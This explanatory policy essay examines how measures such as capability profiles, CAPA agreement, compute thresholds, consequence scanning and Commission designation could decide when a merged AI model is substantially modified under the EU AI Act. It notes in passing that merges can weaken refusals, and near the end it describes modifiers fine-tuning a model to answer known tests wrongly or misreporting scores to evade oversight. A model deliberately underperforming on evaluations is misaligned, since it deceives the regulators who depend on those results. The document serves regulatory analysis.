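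To compare two profiles, Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the L1 distance, which adds up the changes in all the scores and ignores their direction:

L1 = |change in score 1| + |change in score 2| + |change in score 3| + |change in score 4|

An alternative, the L∞ distance, is the largest change in any single score. It would suit a regulator who wants to be sure that no one ability has changed too much. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the L1 distance because it adds up over successive modifications, as long as later changes don't undo earlier ones. For example, if one modification raises the first score by a point and a later one raises the fourth by a point, the L1 distance from the original grows from 1 to 2, while the L∞ distance stays at 1.

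If the distance exceeded a threshold, the modified model would count as new, or at least meet one of several criteria for being new. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold. They regard choosing one as mainly a policy decision, and they had no data on how many modified models each possible threshold would cover.

### Distances for an invented merge

Suppose a base model has the profile (3, 3, 3, 3). One team fine-tunes it to be better at attention and search, which gives (4, 3, 3, 3), and another improves the base model's reasoning, which gives (3, 3, 3, 4). If someone merges the two models and the result keeps both improvements in full, its profile is (4, 3, 3, 4).

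| Compared with | Profile | L1 distance | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (3, 3, 3, 3) | 2 | 1 |
| First parent | (4, 3, 3, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| Second parent | (3, 3, 3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| Better parent in each domain | (4, 3, 3, 4) | 0 | 0 |

With an L1 threshold of 1.5, the merged model is new compared with the base but not compared with either parent. Like the Commission, Pacchiardi and colleagues refer only to "the original model", which doesn't settle the matter. The last row isn't a real model. It stands for a user who has both parents and always asks the better one, and by that standard the merge has added nothing. (A profile cannot show whether the merged model can use both abilities in a single task, which might be the main reason to merge.)

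Measuring from the base captures every change since its release, but it attributes the fine-tuners' work to the person who merged their models. Measuring from the nearest parent isolates what the merge added, but it allows a large change to build up through a series of small ones. For example, two more merges of the same kind could bring the profile to (4, 4, 4, 4), which is 4 away from the base, even though each merge moved the model only 1 from its nearest parent.

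One way around this would be to compare a merged model with its last ancestor that was tested and documented for the authorities. Regulators know little about anything that came later, so the distance between the two models would show how out of date their information is. For most public merges, that ancestor would probably be the base model. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not propose this comparison, but it fits their method without any change to the arithmetic.

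Real merges usually lose some of each parent's skill. If the merged profile were (3.8, 3, 3, 3.8), the L1 distance from the base would fall to 1.6, but the distance from either parent would still be 1, because the loss of 0.2 in one skill and the gain of 0.8 in the other both count as change. A badly failed merge with the profile (1, 1, 1, 1) would be 8 away from the base, which would make it the clearest case of a new model on this measure, even though it would probably be the least dangerous.

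The problem is probably common, since Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them. A regulator concerned with risk could count only increases in capability. The intact merge's distance from the base would then still be 2, and the failed merge's would drop to 0.

### Comparing answers one by one

Two models can have the same profile and still answer individual questions differently. The study's other direct measure, Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), detects such differences. Goel and colleagues introduced it in 2025 to compare pairs of models on multiple-choice tests. Its formula is

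CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. The result is 1 for models that always make the same choice with certainty, 0 for models that agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative for models that agree less often than that.

The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option. A simpler version uses only the chosen answers. Suppose a parent and a merged model each get 60 of 100 questions right, every question has four options, and the models choose the same option 80 times. By chance, they would both be right 0.6 × 0.6 of the time, and would both choose the same one of the three wrong options 0.4 × 0.4 × ⅓ of the time. The expected agreement is therefore about 0.413, and

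CAPA = (0.80 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413) ≈ 0.66

The merged model is as accurate as its parent, but the score shows that it does not behave like a copy. Under this approach, a model would count as new if its CAPA with the original fell below a threshold, which Pacchiardi and colleagues again leave to policymakers to set.

CAPA can also miss a change that a profile would show. A merged model might answer every easy and moderately hard question exactly as its parent did but do far better at the next level of difficulty. Its profile would change considerably, but its CAPA might stay high because most of its answers were the same.

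The result depends strongly on the choice of questions, which can be useful because, as Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest, a regulator could choose small tests in areas of particular concern. WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that Hu and colleagues gave to their merges, would be an obvious candidate. CAPA doesn't show whether the new answers are better or worse, so the regulator would also have to check accuracy. But CAPA requires the tester to record each model's answer to every question, and a researcher needs those records to find out whether a merged model solves problems that both parents got wrong.

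### What a broad profile misses

Pacchiardi and colleagues chose profiles over CAPA because a broad measure seemed more appropriate for the AI Act, which defines general-purpose models by their wide range of tasks. They acknowledge that profiles are suitable if a model should count as new when its behaviour changes across many tasks, but not if the modification only made it better at a few specific ones.

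A hazardous capability may consist of only a few specific tasks. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 questions in a reasoning test concern dangerous viruses, and that a merge raises the number of these answered correctly from zero to ten. The overall score rises by one percentage point. A score near 50 per cent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a regulator could easily dismiss the rise as noise. Tests that focus on hazardous topics would show the improvement clearly.

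Profiles also don't measure safeguards. Two merged models could both have the profile (4, 3, 3, 4) even if one refuses harmful requests and the other answers them. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities (what it tends to do) can change its risk while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave the details to future work. This omission is serious for merging, because the evidence that merges can weaken safeguards is much stronger than the evidence that they can create hazardous capabilities.

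### Looking for a cheaper proxy

Testing two models thoroughly takes some effort, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider measuring the modification itself by its monetary cost, its compute, the amount and variety of data it used, or its strength. They consider fine-tuning (including distillation), removing information from a model, pruning weights, and quantisation, and say this list of modifications isn't exhaustive. Merging is not on the list, but it belongs there as much as the others because it also changes a model's weights and behaviour.

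Merging has most in common with quantisation. The study's table of proxies lists cost, compute and data as not applicable to quantisation, leaving only the strength of the change, such as how far a developer lowers the precision of the weights. For a merge, strength could mean the size of the coefficients or the distance between the merged weights and those of the base model.

Pacchiardi and colleagues would use such a proxy only after an experiment had shown that it works. Researchers would vary the proxy systematically across several models, measure how each model's profile changed, and set a threshold if the proxy predicted the change well. For merging, they would have to vary the choice and number of parent models, the merging method and the coefficients.

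For now, a regulator would have to test the merged model itself rather than rely on comparisons of weights. In experiments by Hitit and colleagues, a limit on how far the weights moved would mainly have identified damaged merges. Ueda and colleagues could not tell from the similarity of the parents' weights whether the merged model would outperform the better parent.

### Compute and consequence scanning

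Hacker and Holweg begin with the risk that a modification creates. They reject two simpler rules. One would treat every fine-tuning run as potentially substantial until a full evaluation showed otherwise, which would be too much work for many small firms. The other would rely on the compute threshold alone, which is clear and easy to apply but misses small changes with large effects, such as a short fine-tuning run that makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.

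The proposed compute-and-consequence-scanning test combines a compute threshold with an assessment of risk. A modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the original compute or if a consequence scan reveals major risks. The modifier can rebut the result with extensive evidence.

Consequence scanning is a structured way of asking whom a change could affect and how. Hacker and Holweg take it from an engineering method called failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them by how severe they are, how often they would occur and how hard they are to detect. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually pass the scan, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not, even if the run was short. Disabling a model's refusals by altering its weights would also normally count as a substantial change,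 and they say explicitly that using little compute does not exempt it.

The paper's table of modifications doesn't include merging, but the consequence scan could cover any change to the weights. The examples below show how the scan might work for four merges, all far below the compute threshold.

| What is merged | What a scan would probably find | Provider under this test? |
|---|---|---|
| French and bookkeeping specialists | No major new risk | No |
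| A mathematics model and an uncensored model | Weaker refusals | Yes |
| A virology model and one that plans laboratory work | A possible hazardous combination | Probably |
| Two ordinary specialists, one with damaged safeguards | Nothing, if based on descriptions alone | No |

The test handles the second and third merges much better than the one-third rule because its result depends on what the parents are. It has trouble with the fourth merge, because a scan that relied on descriptions would miss a parent like the school mathematics model in the SafeMERGE experiments, which had stopped refusing many harmful requests even though its training data was harmless.

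Hacker and Holweg call for a "technically informed" scan but don't specify exactly how much testing it involves. For a merge, it should include at least a basic set of harmful requests, which a hobbyist can run in a few minutes. Giving the same requests to each parent model would also show whether the merge inherited a fault, as in the comparison Hacker and Holweg propose for dividing liability.

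Becoming a provider would not by itself lead to more testing, because providers of open merged models have almost no duties below the systemic-risk tier. Hacker and Holweg would apply the systemic-risk duties only to modifications that affect systemic risk, so most merges that failed the scan would stay in the lower tier.

Hacker and Holweg also propose new duties between these two levels. Anyone who made a substantial modification would have to do a proportionate risk evaluation before release, while someone who made a minor one would need only an internal analysis and some documentation. These duties would probably address risky merges better than the change in status would. They would require new rules, which Hacker and Holweg suggest the Commission adopt in a delegated act, a type of binding supplementary legislation.

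The test's main weakness is that it leaves a lot to judgement. It doesn't define a major risk numerically, and the person who does the scan benefits from publishing the model. Even careful people could disagree about the virology merge, and someone careless would find nothing wrong with any of the four.

### Other criteria for people who modify models

Regulators could also use criteria other than compute, capability and risk. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares 15 criteria that regulators could use to decide which modifiers a law covers. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another developer's model, including by changing its weights. Someone who merges models fits this definition, although none of the paper's examples is a merge.

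In their view, a good criterion should track risk closely, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many people. None of the 15 criteria does well on all four. The table lists some of them, with their likely effect on merges added.

| Criterion | Weakness noted by Williams and colleagues | Effect on merges |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the modification | Misses cheap changes that increase risk | Misses almost all |
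| Compute used | Misses low-compute changes that increase risk | Misses almost all |
| Type of fine-tuning data | Misses changes other than fine-tuning | Misses plain merges, which use no data |
| Type of modification | Ignores how large the change is | Could name merging, but would cover harmless merges too |
| Increase in running cost | Applies only to some modifications | Misses merges, which normally cost no more to run |
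| Compute used for the original model | Ignores the modification | Covers every merge of a large model |
| Gain in capability | Needs tests after the change | Covers merges that gain ability |
| Compute-equivalent gain | Hard to measure and interpret | Covers merges that gain ability |

To show why cost and compute are weak tests, Williams and colleagues give the example of a small amount of fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. They also warn that if a rule covers only certain techniques, such as fine-tuning, people may develop others to get around it. Merging already exists and would be an alternative to fine-tuning, though nobody invented it for that purpose.

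Compute-equivalent gain is the criterion closest to the existing law. It is the amount of extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement as the modification. If a merge improved a model as much as 40 per cent more training compute would have, its compute-equivalent gain would be above the law's one-third threshold, even though the merge itself used almost no compute. A regulator could therefore keep that threshold and still cover powerful merges. But the estimate would depend on the benchmark, and the many merges that gain a percentage point or less would be hard to distinguish from noise.

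Williams and colleagues sketch a test that combines several criteria. It asks:

1. Does the law already cover the original model?
2. Has the modifier knowingly or intentionally altered its safeguards in a significant way?
3. If not, does the modifier have some other reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk?

The modifier must register if the answer is yes to the first question and to at least one of the other two. They must also show either that the risk has not become unacceptable or that they have taken effective measures against it. Reasons to believe there is a risk could include high compute use, a warning from the original developer, and a marked improvement on tasks in high-risk fields.

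A merge has several original models, so the first question would have to be whether the law covers any of them. If the law covered only the most capable models, this question would exclude most hobbyists' merges. Deliberately merging an uncensored model into a covered one would fall under the second question, regardless of how much compute the merge used. If a merge lost refusals by accident, its treatment would depend on the third question.

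This gives people who merge models a reason not to test them. Someone who publishes a merge without looking at its answers has no particular reason to believe anything is wrong, while someone who checks and finds a problem has to register. A regulator could remove this incentive by treating modifiers as if they knew whatever a basic test would have shown. Williams and colleagues do not propose this, though they acknowledge that the regulatory test leaves the modifier to judge the risk.

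Other industries also regulate modifications. A company that wants to alter a certified aircraft, for example, needs a supplemental type certificate, which covers both the new part and its effect on the whole aircraft. This approach suits merging better than checking each parent model separately, because some faults appear only in the combination. But the certificate builds on a design that the authorities have already approved, and no authority approves open-weight models in this way before release.

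### Designation by the Commission

The Commission's power to designate systemic-risk models under Article 51 of the AI Act does not depend on a compute threshold. The Commission can use this power on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

The Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII. As adopted in 2024, the annex lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach in the European market and its number of registered users. Hacker and Holweg treat these criteria as a backstop for cases where the compute presumption gives the wrong result.

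Most of the annex's criteria would not distinguish a merged model from its parents. The merged model usually has the same number of parameters as one parent, handles the same types of input and output, and inherits its parents' training data and compute. Its reach is also hard to establish. The annex presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the European Union have access to a model, but people who download open weights need not register with the person who merged them. The Commission would therefore have to rely mainly on capability tests.

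The Act also leaves uncertain how capable the merged model would have to be. Its standard is "the most advanced" models, but it does not specify a date. Hacker and Holweg describe two readings. In the first, the standard rises with every new leading model, so a merge of last year's open models would rarely meet it. In the second, which they prefer, the standard stays reasonably stable and is based on the leading models of August 2024. A merge could meet this standard much more easily, but its parent models might well meet it too, in which case merging would not have made the model a systemic risk.

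Designation doesn't burden hobbyists unless the Commission selects their model, and they can't avoid it by keeping compute low. It would suit a well-known merge, such as one of the Chimeras, if tests showed that the model was capable enough, but it would be impractical for a repository with thousands of merges because the Commission has to examine models one at a time. Like a count of total compute, designation determines a model's tier but not who has to carry out the duties.

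### The case for leaving small modifiers alone

All these tests assume that somebody should regulate people who merge models, at least in some cases. Williams and colleagues reasonably argue that governments should instead begin with voluntary guidance for modifiers and duties for the original developers, and add direct duties for modifiers only if serious harms continue. They found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", although this may be partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

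Their case rests largely on the problems direct regulation would cause. Modifiers are numerous and varied, and many do useful work that the original developer lacks the time and expertise to do. Compliance costs would be hardest on the smallest modifiers, and some would stop publishing. Others would ignore the law because they lacked the means to comply or thought they would never be caught. The authorities would have many more people to supervise, and there may not be enough experts to prepare or check proper safety assessments for all of them.

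Regulating merging may also have little benefit. If both parent models are public, anyone can download them and repeat the merge in minutes, so removing one merged model from a repository achieves little. A person who wants to cause harm can also merge models without publishing the result. A rule for people who publish merges would mostly affect people with no harmful intentions, though it could still stop unsafe models from spreading by accident.

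Anyone who would exempt small modifiers from the rules has to rely on someone else to manage the risks. Williams and colleagues would turn first to base developers, requiring them to consider likely modifications when they assess a model's risks. A developer could leave a safety margin for improvements that others might make, or state in the licence which modifications are unsafe. For merging, it could fine-tune a few versions of its own model, merge them, and test the results before release. These tests would give some idea of how well the safeguards survive merging, but they could not cover the combinations that other people would later make.

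Duties on upstream developers are least effective for the models that people merge most, which are those with open weights. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can monitor fine-tuning, check who its customers are and cut off access. Williams and colleagues accept that many such measures are impractical for open models. If the law held developers strictly responsible for later modifications, some would probably stop releasing weights, which would prevent harmless merges as well as dangerous ones.

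Platforms could screen uploads and ask uploaders to list a merged model's parent models. Williams and colleagues mention that governments could encourage this, but they leave platforms outside their study. Platform checks would reach far more merges than the Commission could, without requiring hobbyists to understand the AI Act. They would not reach models that people share elsewhere.

Liability law needs no threshold, can deal with risks that nobody foresaw, and imposes no costs on people whose models do no harm. But it applies only after harm has occurred, and Williams and colleagues point out that injured people may struggle to prove that a developer was careless and that this caused the harm. It is especially unlikely to deter anonymous uploaders, whom a claimant may never find, and hobbyists, who could not pay for a large-scale disaster.

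The argument for restraint is strong for the vast majority of merges, which combine small models with ordinary skills. It is weaker when the parents are among the most capable open models, which an individual with a modest budget can merge. Williams and colleagues consider the size of the downstream developer a poor indicator of risk. An exemption based on the capability of the parent models would therefore make more sense than one for small companies and individuals.

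### Comparing the options

The table compares how the options would apply to a merge of open-weight models. The entries are estimates, since nobody has tried most of these rules on merges.

| Option | Which merges it would catch | Cost to hobbyists | Ease of evasion | Legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third compute rule | Practically none | A short calculation | No need to evade it | High for the figure, low for "significant change" |
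| Capability profile | Those with broad changes in ability | Tests of two or more models | Moderate | High, once regulators set a threshold and a comparison model |
| CAPA on selected questions | Those whose answers change in the chosen areas | A smaller set of tests | Moderate | As for profiles |
| Compute and consequence scanning | Those with visibly risky parents or combinations | A written analysis and perhaps a basic test | Easy for a careless or dishonest person | Low |
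| Combined test by Williams and colleagues | Known risks in models the law already covers | None for most small models | Fairly easy, by not testing | Medium |
| Commission designation | Highly capable ones that the Commission notices | None before designation | Easy to go unnoticed | High after a decision, low before |
| No direct duties for modifiers | None before harm occurs | None | Easy for anonymous uploaders | Depends on liability law |

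Capability tests are harder to evade than a compute threshold because the person who merges the models has to alter the merged model, for example by fine-tuning it to give wrong answers on a known test. This takes some skill, and a regulator could respond by keeping some questions secret. But if modifiers run the tests themselves, they can misreport the scores, so a platform or the AI Office would need to run random checks.

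Testing takes little compute. Asking an 8-billion-weight model 10,000 questions, with 500 tokens for each, would take an Nvidia A100 a little over four minutes at its peak rate. Testing the base model, two parents and the merged model would take about 17 minutes. Preparing good questions is much more expensive, especially on hazardous subjects, but one institution could do it for everyone.

Deciding how to use the scores is harder, because regulators still have no threshold for a significant change and no agreed model to compare a merge with. Researchers could provide some of the evidence by measuring the profiles of several hundred public merges whose parents are known. Regulators could then see how many merges each threshold would cover, and how much that number depends on whether they compare a merge with the base model or with a parent.
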